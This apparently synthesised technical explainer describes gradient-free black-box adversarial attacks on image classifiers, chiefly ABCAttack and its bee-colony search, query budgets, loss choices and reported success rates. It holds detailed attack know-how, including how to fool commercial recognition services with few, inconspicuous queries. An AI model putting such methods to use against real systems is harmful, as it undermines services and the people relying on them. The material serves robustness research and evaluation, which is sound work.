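# Gradient-free black-box attacks on image classifiers, including ABCAttack

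## What an attacker sees, may change and must count

An image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed set, such as "ostrich", "fox" or the digit 7. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person still sees the original class but the classifier assigns another. The difference between the altered picture and the original is called the perturbation. Much of the early research on attacking deep networks assumed that the attacker had the network and could compute with its weights. Someone attacking a commercial image-recognition service can usually only submit pictures and try to work out a perturbation from the answers. *ABCAttack* (Cao, Si and colleagues, 2022) searches for one with the artificial bee colony algorithm, an optimisation method modelled on how honeybees look for nectar.

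The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). For every network and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label, and many of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to dating the field from that paper. Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper cited here from a later online copy.

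### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Inception-v3, a network that many attack papers use as a target, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 numbers. From these it computes one real number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

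The probabilities add up to one, and the label is the class with the largest probability. Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, fox and dog, gives a photograph of a cat the logits 3.40, 0.85 and 0. Their exponentials are about 30, 2.3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 and the label is "cat". Tripling all three logits keeps the same label but raises the cat's probability to 0.9995. A model's confidence can therefore change without changing any of its labels, which will matter when the attacker has to choose what to minimise.

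The gradient of a score with respect to the picture is a list of 268,203 slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is how fast the score rises or falls as that number changes. Back propagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes all of them in one backward pass. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes back propagation as giving the effect of each pixel value on the confidence scores. An attacker who has the slopes can simply move every input number a little in the direction that lowers the correct class's score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives a fast way of making adversarial examples from the view that networks behave largely like linear functions.

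Some arithmetic shows why linearity is enough. Suppose every slope has a size of 0.0001 and the attacker may move each value by 0.05. If all the moves push a logit the same way, it shifts by 268,203 × 0.05 × 0.0001, or about 1.34, roughly half the gap between cat and fox. If the attacker picks the directions at random, the moves mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.003. An attacker without the gradient therefore mainly lacks the sign of each slope. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast between random and purpose-made changes in handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Purpose-made perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

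### Four kinds of access

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and uses them to compute the true gradient. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and moves the result back inside the permitted region (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). Few real attackers know this much, but evaluators use white-box attacks because they come closest to a worst case.

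In a score-based attack, the classifier returns class probabilities or other scores for each image submitted. In a decision-based attack, it returns only the predicted label, as with a face-recognition tool that reports "match" or "no match". *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, adds an intermediate case in which the service returns scores for only the few most likely labels. Google's Cloud Vision works this way because it draws on tens of thousands of labels and few customers would want a score for each.

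An attacker may also have a substitute model that does the same task as the target. They run a white-box attack on the substitute and submit the result to the target, hoping that it transfers. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "no-box" for attackers who have only a substitute and cannot query the target. Attackers who can query the target can also use a substitute to suggest where to search. This can save queries, but the savings can be overstated. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) points out that the query count leaves out the resources needed to train the substitute, which are substantial for large image collections.

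Any access other than white-box is commonly called "black-box", although the term suggests that attackers know less than they do. Biggio and Roli note that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess from the task what sort of pictures it was trained on.

### The problem the attacker solves

Andriushchenko and colleagues state the attack as a constrained optimisation problem. Let x be the original picture, y its correct class, x′ the altered picture and f(x′) the scores that come back. The attacker tries to

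minimise L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every value of x′ lying between 0 and 1.

L is the loss, a number the attacker computes from the answer and wants to drive down. The perturbation bound ε is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in some norm. An untargeted attack succeeds when the label of x′ is anything but y. A targeted attack needs one chosen label t, which is harder, and how much harder depends on t. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, accordingly report results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest, and one drawn at random. (In older security writing "targeted" can mean something else, an attack on a particular user or sample.)

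Szegedy and colleagues had set the problem up the other way round, as a search for the smallest perturbation that produces a given label. Carlini and Wagner also use this form, as do most decision-based attacks. The result is a distance between the original image and the altered one. Published tables sometimes list a 100% success rate with no cap on this distance beside a 100% success rate within ε = 0.05, though these are different achievements.

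Three norms are commonly used to measure how much an image has changed. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes together, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Shifting every value by 0.05 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.05, an L2 norm of 2.77 and an L0 norm of 1,024. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 makes all three norms equal 1.

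Distortion figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. The L2 norm grows with the size of the image, so shifting every value by 0.05 gives a larger norm on a larger image, reaching 25.9 on an Inception-v3 input. Papers also use different measures. Carlini and Wagner's L0 counts pixels, while some attacks count colour channels, which can triple the figure. Szegedy and colleagues report root-mean-square distortion, so their 0.058 on a 784-pixel digit corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.6. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms tracks human perception closely, but use them because the rest of the literature does.

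To stay within an L-infinity bound, an attacker clips the image after every change, setting each value to the nearest number between max(0, x − ε) and min(1, x + ε), where x is the original value. With ε = 0.05, a value that began at 0.50 may end between 0.45 and 0.55, and one that began at 0.98 may end between 0.93 and 1.00. For an L2 bound, an attacker can scale the perturbation down to length ε and then clip the image to valid pixel values.

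The meaning of ε depends on the pixel scale. A bound of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is also 0.05 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, but it is 0.1 from −1 to 1 and 12.75 on the 0-to-255 scale of most image files. Cao and colleagues use 0.05, 0.1 and 12 for models with different input ranges, and they write the last as 0.05 × 255. A bound of 12 is slightly tighter, at 0.047 on the 0-to-1 scale. Image files store whole levels, so 12 is also the largest change a saved file can hold within the 0.05 bound, since 13 would be 0.051. An attack that works in fractions may change a value by 12.75 levels. Saving the image then rounds the change up, which breaks the bound, or down, which may shrink the perturbation enough to restore the correct label. Carlini and Wagner round to whole levels before they count a success. Many papers avoid the rounding problem by choosing a bound such as 8/255, which is exactly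 eight levels.

### Searching with and without a gradient estimate

A query attacker can use the answers in two quite different ways, and Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, write both down in one notation. In gradient estimation, the attacker nudges the picture by a small amount μ in m random directions u_1, …, u_m and averages the resulting changes in the loss L:

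estimated gradient = (1/m) × Σ [(L(x + μu_i) − L(x)) / μ] × u_i

Estimating the gradient takes m + 1 submissions. The attacker then steps along the estimate as a white-box attacker would along the true gradient. Random search doesn't estimate the gradient. The attacker submits one altered picture, keeps it if the loss fell by any amount, and otherwise discards it.

In gradient-free search, the attacker compares the scores of candidate pictures and never estimates a slope. Random search and ABCAttack both work this way. Authors' labels are a poor guide to which methods are gradient-free. Chen and colleagues call ZOO "derivative-free" because it never uses the true gradient, yet it estimates slopes pixel by pixel. A method estimates a slope if it divides the difference between two of the classifier's answers by a step size.

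Gradient-free search also works on models without usable gradients, such as those with a non-differentiable step. On ordinary deep networks, Suya and colleagues find that gradient estimation does better when the aim is the smallest possible perturbation, while gradient-free search does better when the perturbation bound is fixed, especially in the L-infinity norm.

### What to minimise

The attacker still has to choose L. For an untargeted attack, L can be the probability of the true class, the logarithm of that probability (the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed), or the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin falls below zero exactly when the label changes. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute the margin in logits, because log p_y − log p_k equals z_y − z_k.

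In the table, a hypothetical perturbation of the cat photograph lowers the cat's logit by 0.1. The last column shows the same change for a model that is almost certain.

| Loss | Value at (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | Fall after the perturbation | Fall when the output was (0.9999, 0.00007, 0.00003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | 0.90 | 0.0094 | 0.00001 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −0.105 | 0.0105 | 0.00001 |
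| Margin in probabilities | 0.83 | 0.016 | 0.00002 |
| Margin in logits | 2.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The perturbation made the same progress in both cases, but the near-certain model's raw probability hardly changed because softmax flattens out near one. The slope of p_y with respect to its own logit is p_y(1 − p_y), which is 0.09 at p_y = 0.90 and about 0.0001 at p_y = 0.9999.

Chen and colleagues call the logarithm "essential" for just this reason, since a well-trained network often puts nearly all the probability on one class. The table suggests a more exact version of the claim. The logarithm of the true-class probability flattens out as badly as the probability does; what keeps the signal alive is the difference of two logarithms, which is the form that Chen and colleagues in fact use. Croce and Hein document the white-box side of the problem. On one CIFAR-10 model the cross-entropy gradient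 was zero at almost every pixel value, and PGD failed, until they divided the logits by a constant. (For a targeted attack the logarithm does help by itself, because the target's probability starts near zero, where the logarithm is steep.)

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in white-box attacks on handwritten digits. With a random target, attacks using the margin in probabilities succeeded on 44% to 74% of images, depending on how they kept pixel values in range, while attacks using the margin in logits succeeded on all of them. They also measured a gradient that follows the target's probability, which averaged about one millionth near the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

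Less of this carries over to gradient-free search than one might expect. A search that uses only whether the loss fell will accept the same pictures under p_y and log p_y, since the logarithm preserves order. Flatness harms such a search through rounding. A service that reports four decimals would return 0.9999 both before and after the perturbation in the last column, and taking the logarithm cannot recover the lost digits.

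The margin, by contrast, can change the order. Suppose one candidate picture gives (0.86, 0.07, 0.07) and another gives (0.87, 0.11, 0.02). The first is better by true-class probability, but the second is better by margin, at 0.76 against 0.79, because the probability the cat lost has gone to a single rival. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) compared the two measures by running Square Attack, a random search, against ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with the log-probability and 98.7% with the margin. The gap is wide, though the samples were only about a hundred images, and the two rates may rest on different numbers of runs, since exactly a hundred single runs cannot produce 98.7%. Tariolle and Yger expect a smaller gap when there are only ten classes for the lost probability to scatter over, but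 they did not test this.

Some attacks still use the raw probability. ABCAttack minimises it in untargeted attacks, as does *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), which paints thin rectangles onto the picture.

### Counting queries

A query is one image submitted to the classifier and the answer received. The number of queries matters in these attacks because, as Suya and colleagues explain, services charge for queries and limit their rate, and a long run of near-identical images can look suspicious. They make an exception for a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where queries are unlimited.

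Queries are easy to confuse with iterations. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that producing one new candidate can take several queries, so an attack may complete fewer iterations than the number of queries it is allowed. Tariolle and Yger state their limits in iterations. SimBA, one of the attacks they run, tries a change in one direction and, if that fails, in the opposite one. It averages 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration, so their limit of 10,000 iterations can mean as many as 15,000 queries.

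The query budget is the number of queries allowed per image before the attempt counts as a failure. Cao and colleagues allow 10,000 for small pictures and 30,000 for ImageNet. Croce and Hein give Square Attack 5,000 in their standard test suite. An attempt usually ends at the first adversarial example or when the budget runs out. An attack that stops at its first success tends to return a picture that has only just crossed into the wrong class, which is another reason to check that the picture is still misclassified after rounding.

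The success rate is the share of correctly classified test images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within both the bound and the budget. It excludes images the classifier already gets wrong, because they would count as successes without any attack. Papers on defences more often report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier gets right both before and after the attack. Robust accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy without an attack multiplied by one minus the success rate. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), the target classifies 9,498 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly, and SimBA succeeds on 99.81% of those at a bound of 8/255. The attack fails on about 18 images, which gives a robust accuracy of 0.18%.

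In the same experiment, SimBA needed an average of 233 queries and a median of 116, while Square Attack needed an average of 147 and a median of 67. The averages are about twice the medians because a minority of difficult images uses a large share of the queries. The median describes a typical image, but an evaluator budgeting queries for the whole test set needs the average.

Averages also depend on how failures are counted. Cao and colleagues average over successful attacks only, while Gupta and colleagues count each failure as using the full query limit. If an attack succeeds on nine images after 200 queries each and fails on a tenth image after reaching the limit of 10,000, the average is 200 by the first method and 1,180 by the second. The success-only average can even rise when an attack improves, because, as *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026)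 observes, hard images enter the average only once the attack succeeds on them. Tariolle and Yger also plot the success rate against the number of iterations allowed, which shows how many attacks fail at each limit.

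## How ABCAttack searches for a misclassified image

ABCAttack keeps ten altered copies of the original picture at a time. In each round it makes new copies by mixing existing ones, submits them to the classifier, and replaces an old copy with a new one that scores at least as well. The scheme and its terms, such as "bees" and "nectar", come from a general optimisation method that is 17 years older than the attack.

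### The artificial bee colony algorithm

Dervis Karaboga of Erciyes University in Türkiye introduced the artificial bee colony algorithm in 2005 to minimise or maximise functions of many variables. It is modelled on how a hive gathers nectar. A forager that has found flowers returns and dances, bees waiting in the hive tend to follow the dances for the richest flowers, and foragers abandon flowers that have run dry. In a table on the algorithm's official website, Erciyes University's *Artificial Bee Colony (ABC) Algorithm*, a food source stands for a possible solution and its nectar for how good that solution is. "Employed bee", "onlooker" and "scout" are names for three ways of producing a new solution.

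Karaboga and Basturk (2007), in *A powerful and efficient algorithm for numerical function optimization*, describe the procedure in full. It starts with a set of random solutions and then repeats a cycle of three stages. In the employed stage, the algorithm takes each solution x_i in turn, picks another solution x_k and one variable j at random, and proposes a new value for that variable:

v_ij = x_ij + φ_ij × (x_ij − x_kj)

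Here φ_ij is a random number between −1 and 1. The changed solution replaces the old one only if it is at least as good, a rule called greedy selection. The onlooker stage uses the same formula and greedy rule, but it chooses which solutions to change at random, with better solutions more likely to be chosen. There are as many onlookers as employed bees, so a good solution may get several tries in one cycle and a poor one none. In the scout stage, the algorithm discards a solution that has gone too long without improving and puts a random new one in its place. Karaboga and Basturk allow at most one scout per cycle.

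The formula needs no preset step size. The proposed value falls somewhere between the partner's value and a point equally far on the other side of the current value, so the step length depends on how far apart the two solutions are. Karaboga and Basturk note that the steps therefore shrink automatically as the search approaches an optimum. The formula does not take into account which of the two solutions is better. The search improves only by comparing scores afterwards, which is why the method counts as gradient-free.

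For the lottery, the algorithm first has to turn a quantity that should be small into one that should be large. Erciyes University's *Detailed Pseudocode of the ABC Algorithm* does this as follows, where f_i is the value to be minimised and is not negative:

fit_i = 1 / (1 + f_i)

p_i = fit_i / (fit_1 + … + fit_SN)

SN is the number of solutions, and p_i is the chance that an onlooker picks solution i.

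Karaboga and Basturk tested the algorithm on five standard mathematical functions with 10 to 30 variables, using a population of 125 and up to 1,000 cycles, or about 125,000 function evaluations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, but ABCAttack is limited to 10,000 queries. An attack can succeed with far fewer evaluations because it can stop at any misclassified image within the bound, without finding the function's minimum.

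### Ten noisy copies

Cao and colleagues set out ABCAttack in 23 numbered lines. Lines 1 to 4 create an empty list of candidates, set the best score so far to 100,000, and compute the clipping limits that the attack applies to every new picture before submitting it. The first real score will beat 100,000 because real scores lie between 0 and 1.

Cao and colleagues describe the setting SN as the number of food sources and set it to 20, but line 4 halves it, so the algorithm creates only 10 candidates. The halving comes from the basic ABC algorithm, where half the colony are employed bees with one food source each and the other half are onlookers. In Erciyes University's *ABC algorithm coded using C programming language* (2009), for instance, a colony of 40 has 20 food sources. The 20 in ABCAttack is therefore a colony size, which matters when comparing it with the population sizes of other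 attacks.

Lines 5 to 9 make the ten candidates by adding uniform random noise to the original picture x:

x_i = x + U(−α × δmax, α × δmax)

U denotes a separate random draw for each pixel value, δmax is the perturbation bound, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and a bound of 0.05, each value moves by at most 0.025, so the candidates start well inside the permitted region. The L2 norm of this noise is about 0.8 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 7.5 for a 299-by-299 Inception-v3 input.

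The attack then submits all ten images, using one query each, and records their scores. The score is the probability of the true class in an untargeted attack, or one minus the probability of the target class in a targeted attack. A lower score is better in both cases. Because random noise has so little effect, the ten scores usually start close to each other and to the original image's score.

### Two ways to make a new picture

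The search proper starts at line 10, and lines 11 to 15 are the employed stage. The attack goes through the ten candidates in order and makes one new picture from each, by one of two rules. The original rule is Karaboga's:

new_i = x_i + φ × (x_i − x_k)

The guided rule starts from the best picture found so far instead of from x_i:

new_i = x_best + φ × (x_i − x_k)

Every candidate is the original picture plus a perturbation. Subtracting one candidate from another cancels the original, so one can do the arithmetic on the perturbations alone. For example, if the candidate has changed a pixel value by 0.02, the partner has changed it by −0.01, and φ is 0.5, the original rule gives 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.035. If the best picture has changed the same value by 0.04, the guided rule gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.055, which the attack clips to the bound of 0.05. With φ at −0.5, the original rule would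 give 0.005 and the guided rule 0.025.

Cao and colleagues explain that the original rule searches widely but slowly, while the guided rule is faster but easily gets stuck around a best picture that never leads to a misclassified one. The greedy rule adds to that risk because a guided picture has to match only the candidate it would replace, which is easy for a picture made from the best one. Near-copies of the best picture can therefore fill the population. Both rules rely on differences between candidates, and these shrink to almost nothing once all the candidates look alike.

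The attack therefore mixes the two rules, in proportions that depend on how well it is doing. The first N candidates in the list use the original rule and the rest use the guided one:

N = max((EN − 1) × (best score / original probability) − 1, 1)

EN is the number of candidates, 10, and the original probability is the classifier's probability for the true class of the unaltered picture. That probability was 0.90 for the cat photograph, so the formula reduces to N = 10 × best score − 1. At the start, when the best score is about 0.90, eight candidates use the original rule and two use the guided one. The split is six and four at a best score of 0.70, four and six at 0.50, and one and nine at 0.20 or below.

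Untargeted attacks rarely reach the end of that schedule. If all the probability that "cat" loses goes to one rival, such as "dog", the label changes as soon as the probability of "cat" drops below one half, when four candidates still use the original rule. The search gets closer to the one-and-nine split only when the lost probability is spread over several classes.

For targeted attacks, the formula can make N larger than the number of candidates, because the best score is then one minus the target's probability while the denominator is still the true class's probability. If a classifier gives the true class 0.60 and the target 0.02, for example, N is 13.7, and no candidate uses the guided rule until the target's probability passes about 0.27. Cao and colleagues work through the split only for the untargeted case. They also don't say how to round N, and as printed, the split depends on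 a candidate's place in the list, regardless of its score.

Cao and colleagues compared the mixture with each rule alone on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They report that mixing saved up to a little over 300 queries on average, but they left out the detailed results for lack of space and do not say which dataset or type of attack produced that saving. It would be large for an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, which takes 330 queries on average, and modest for a targeted attack on MNIST, which takes 1,695.

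Two earlier versions of the bee colony algorithm, GABC and ABC/best/1, also search around the best solution. *Time-Based Dance Scheduling for Artificial Bee Colony Algorithm and Its Variants* covers both.

### How many values change, and by what factor

Karaboga and Basturk change one variable per try. Cao and colleagues copy the formula without saying whether they do the same, but they almost certainly change every value in the picture. A single pixel value has very little effect on the score, and 330 single changes would leave nine-tenths of the values in a CIFAR-10 picture as the initial noise set them. Restricting the onlooker stage to part of the picture, as they do, would also make little sense if the employed stage changed only one value.

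It is less clear whether φ is one number for the whole image or a separate number for each value. φ has an index for the value in the original rule but only the candidate's index in the guided rule, which suggests that the guided rule uses a single number. The two versions would search quite differently.

A single factor φ scales every value in the difference between two pictures equally. Suppose that the score changes roughly linearly over small steps, consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' view of these networks, and that the candidate scores 0.74, its partner 0.84 and the best picture 0.70. The guided picture would score about 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.74 − 0.84) = 0.65 if φ = 0.5, which improves on the best, and about 0.75 if φ = −0.5. About half of all guided pictures would therefore score better than the best one before clipping. With a separate factor for each value, helpful and harmful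 changes would mostly cancel out, so the typical gain would be much smaller.

The single factor also has a drawback, because every picture it produces combines the ten existing pictures, which span at most nine independent directions out of 3,072. New directions would have to come from the original rule, clipping, the onlookers' partial changes or restarts.

### One employed stage with numbers

Suppose the attack on the cat photograph has lowered the best score to 0.70, so six candidates use the original rule and four use the guided one. The scores below are invented, but the procedure follows lines 11 to 15 of Cao and colleagues' algorithm.

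| Candidate | Score before | Rule | New picture's score | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | original | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.82 | original | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.80 | original | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.79 | original | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.78 | original | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.76 | original | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.75 | guided | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.74 | guided | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.72 | guided | 0.73 | 0.72 |
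| 10 | 0.70 | guided | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The stage uses ten queries. Four of the new pictures replace old ones, and the attack adds a failure to the counter of each of the other six candidates. Candidate 7's new picture is good enough to replace candidate 7 but no better than the best picture so far. Candidate 8's new picture becomes the best, at 0.69. The attack updates the best picture after every query, so it already searches around the new one for candidates 9 and 10.

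### Onlookers and the shrinking set of pixels

In the onlooker stage, lines 16 to 21, the attack gives some of the candidates another try. It applies the guided rule to a random part of the picture only. The other values presumably stay as they are in the candidate. If d is the number of values in the picture, the number that the attack changes is

(rate × d) / 2 + 1, where rate = (query budget − queries used) / query budget

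For a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 1,537 values at the start, 769 after half of the 10,000 queries, and one at the end. These are colour values, three per pixel, although Cao and colleagues call them pixels.

The ABCAttack paper justifies the shrinking by arguing that the attack should make finer changes as it gets closer to success, but the formula depends on how much of the budget is left. An average successful untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 ends after 330 queries, when the number of values the onlookers change has dropped only from 1,537 to 1,486. In a typical run, the onlookers therefore change about half the picture throughout. The finer changes come only in long runs, where the attack may still be far from success.

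Because the number is tied to the budget, a larger budget slows the shrinking and changes ABCAttack's search, even in its early queries. With many other attacks, an evaluator measuring robustness can run once with a large budget and count the images on which the attack had succeeded after 1,000 or 10,000 queries. ABCAttack strictly needs a separate run for each budget, although the effect is probably small.

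### Which candidates get an onlooker

Before the onlooker stage, the attack computes a selection probability p_i for each candidate. At line 17, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each candidate and runs the onlooker step only if p_i is larger. The ten probabilities add up to one, so on average one candidate passes. With probabilities near 0.1, about 35% of cycles would have no onlooker, 39% one, and 26% two or more. A cycle therefore uses about 11 queries, plus one for every restart.

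Karaboga and Basturk's basic algorithm uses as many onlookers as food sources, which would mean ten onlookers here and about 20 queries per cycle. Each onlooker also picks a solution at random, whereas in ABCAttack each candidate passes with some probability.

A missing step may explain the discrepancy. After computing the probabilities, Erciyes University's pseudocode normalises them into the range from 0 to 1. It gives no formula, but the C program looks up the highest fitness in the population at this point, which suggests dividing by it. The best candidate would then always pass, and the others nearly always. In the worked example, the ten chances would add up to 9.6 instead of 1. Cao and colleagues don't list this step. If their program included it anyway, it ran about 500 cycles on a budget of 10,000 queries. If it followed their published version, it ran about 900, and the onlookers,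 and therefore the shrinking set of pixels, accounted for only about one query in eleven.

It is also unclear which candidates the lottery favours. The basic algorithm computes the probabilities from fit = 1/(1 + f), which is high for good solutions. Cao and colleagues first call this quantity "fitness", but later redefine fitness as the attack's own score, where lower is better. If the lottery uses that score directly, worse candidates get better chances. In the worked example, candidate 1, the worst at 0.84, would have an 11.1% chance of an onlooker, and candidate 8, the best at 0.69, would have a 9.1% chance.

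Converting the scores with 1/(1 + f) first would put the candidates in the right order, but selection would still be close to random. Candidate 8 would have a 10.4% chance of being picked, and candidate 1 would have a 9.6% chance. Scores between 0 and 1 give a fitness between one half and one, so the best possible candidate could never have more than twice the chance of the worst.

The paper does not make clear whether selection uses the conversion step. Cao and colleagues may well have had that step in mind, because they remark that their score is never negative, which matters only for the conversion. But when they describe the selection itself, they mention only the formula that divides each fitness by the total.

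Whether onlookers favour good or poor candidates probably matters less here than in the basic algorithm, because ABCAttack's onlookers build on the best picture whichever candidate they get. If the candidate is poor, the onlooker step overwrites about half of it with values close to the best picture's. The result will often beat the old candidate but not the best picture. If the candidate is itself the best picture, the step tries to improve it directly. Favouring poor candidates therefore means more copying and fewer attempts to improve the best picture, but the preference is slight as long as the scores are close together, and the number of onlookers per cycle makes more difference.

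The attack's code would settle both questions, but Cao and colleagues link only to code for some of the networks they attacked. Erciyes University has released programs in MATLAB, C, Java, Python and Rust, but they implement the basic algorithm. Anyone who reimplements ABCAttack therefore has to choose a version and should report it, along with the average number of queries per cycle.

### Restarts and stopping

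Each candidate has a counter of failed tries. The attack sets the counter to 1 when a new image replaces the candidate, and adds 1 after each failure. In the scout stage (line 22), the attack discards any candidate whose counter exceeds 10, which takes ten failures in a row. It then creates a replacement as it did at the start, by adding fresh noise to the original image. With 11 queries per cycle, a candidate needs about nine cycles, or 100 queries, to collect ten failures.

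A limit of ten failures is very low for the basic algorithm. A common rule of thumb sets the limit by multiplying the number of employed bees by the number of variables. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that would allow 30,720 failures, three times the query budget. The rule suits a method that changes one variable at a time and needs many tries to cover them all. ABCAttack changes the whole picture at once, so ten failures provide more information.

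A restart discards the candidate's progress, but the attack stores the best image separately and keeps using it in the guided rule. The new candidate helps mainly by making the differences between candidates large again, which lengthens the steps of a population that has bunched together. Cao and colleagues set no limit on the number of restarts per cycle, so a stalled population could lose most of its members at once.

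Tied scores can prevent restarts. ABCAttack accepts a new picture even if its score only equals the old one's, and then resets the counter, whereas Erciyes University's C program requires a strict improvement. Suppose a service rounds scores to four decimals and returns 0.9999 for every candidate. ABCAttack would accept every new picture, so the candidates would wander at random and no counter would reach the limit. Wandering may eventually lead to a picture with a different score, but until then the attack would get no restarts.

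The attack checks whether to stop only at the start of each cycle (line 10). Taken literally, this means that an attack that succeeds on the first query of a cycle would continue to the end of the cycle, using around ten more queries. Cao and colleagues say elsewhere that the loop ends early on success, so their program may check more often.

The ABCAttack paper does not specify which image to check for misclassification. Checking only the image with the best score can miss an adversarial example. Suppose one candidate for the cat photograph has probabilities of 0.38 for cat, 0.31 for fox and 0.31 for dog, and another has 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19. The first has the better score because its cat probability is lower, but its label is still "cat". The second is already an adversarial example because its label is "fox". An implementation should therefore check the label the classifier returns for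 every candidate.

Using the margin as the score would make the ranking agree with the label, but the formula that splits the candidates between the two rules would also have to change. That formula divides the best score by a probability, and a margin can be negative or, in logits, far larger than one.

### The settings

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colony size (SN) | 20 | Gives 10 candidates, and so 10 employed queries per cycle |
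| Initial noise (α) | 0.5 | Spreads the first candidates over half the permitted range |
| Perturbation bound (δmax) | 0.3 for MNIST, 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Caps the change to any value, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Failure limit | 10 | Sets how long a stalled candidate survives |
| Query budget | 10,000 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 30,000 for ImageNet | Ends the attempt, and sets how fast the onlookers' share of the picture shrinks |

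To choose the colony size, Cao and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with every even number from 10 to 30. With a colony of 10, which gives only five candidates, the success rate was 92.9% on MNIST, 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 76.67% on ImageNet. The rate was roughly stable from 14 upwards. As the colony grew, average queries fell at first and then slowly rose, since every extra candidate adds a query to each cycle. The size with the lowest average differed by dataset, ranging from 12 to 30, and they chose 20 as a compromise.

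The figure of 12 was for ImageNet with α at 1.0, where the attack succeeded on only 84.67% of images. The averages leave out failed attacks, so a small colony that fails on the hard images can seem to need few queries for that reason alone.

Cao and colleagues then held the colony size at 20 and raised α from 0.1 to 1.0. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger α meant fewer queries and a larger L2 norm in the final image, while the success rate hardly changed. One reason is that the candidates start further from the original. Another is that both update rules multiply differences between candidates, which grow in proportion to α, so the first steps are also longer. They chose 0.5 as a trade-off between the number of queries and visible change. An evaluator who cares only whether an image stays within the L-infinity bound could reasonably choose a higher α on these two datasets.

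Cao and colleagues saw no clear trend on ImageNet. The success rate was between 89.33% and 92.00% for most values of α but fell to 83.33% at 0.3 and 84.67% at 1.0. There is no obvious reason for the dip at 0.3, which may be due to the small sample. The main ImageNet experiment used 500 images, but the tuning runs appear to have used 150, since 84.67% is 127 out of 150 but not a whole number out of 500, and the other ImageNet percentages from these runs also fit 150. With 150 images, chance alone would commonly move a success rate of 85% by about three points either way, so these runs give little reason to prefer 0.5 to the values near it.

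## What the ABCAttack experiments found

Cao and colleagues attacked three undefended classifiers, using a colony size of 20 and an α of 0.5. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are the ones Carlini and Wagner used, and several earlier query attacks also targeted them. The MNIST network labels 99.51% of test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 78.91%, which is low for that dataset. The ImageNet target is Inception-v3.

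Cao's team ran untargeted attacks on the first 1,000 correctly classified test images from each small dataset and on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet images. For the targeted attacks, they took the first 111 correctly classified images from each small dataset and aimed each at all nine wrong labels, for a total of 999 attacks per dataset. They report no targeted attacks on ImageNet.

| Test | L-infinity bound | Query budget | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures counted at the full budget |
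|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 0.3 | 10,000 | 100% | 629 | 629 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.05 | 10,000 | 98.6% | 330 | 465 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.05 | 30,000 | 90.0% | 2,759 | 5,483 |
| MNIST, targeted | 0.3 | 10,000 | 94.89% | 1,695 | 2,119 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.05 | 10,000 | 82.3% | 851 | 2,470 |

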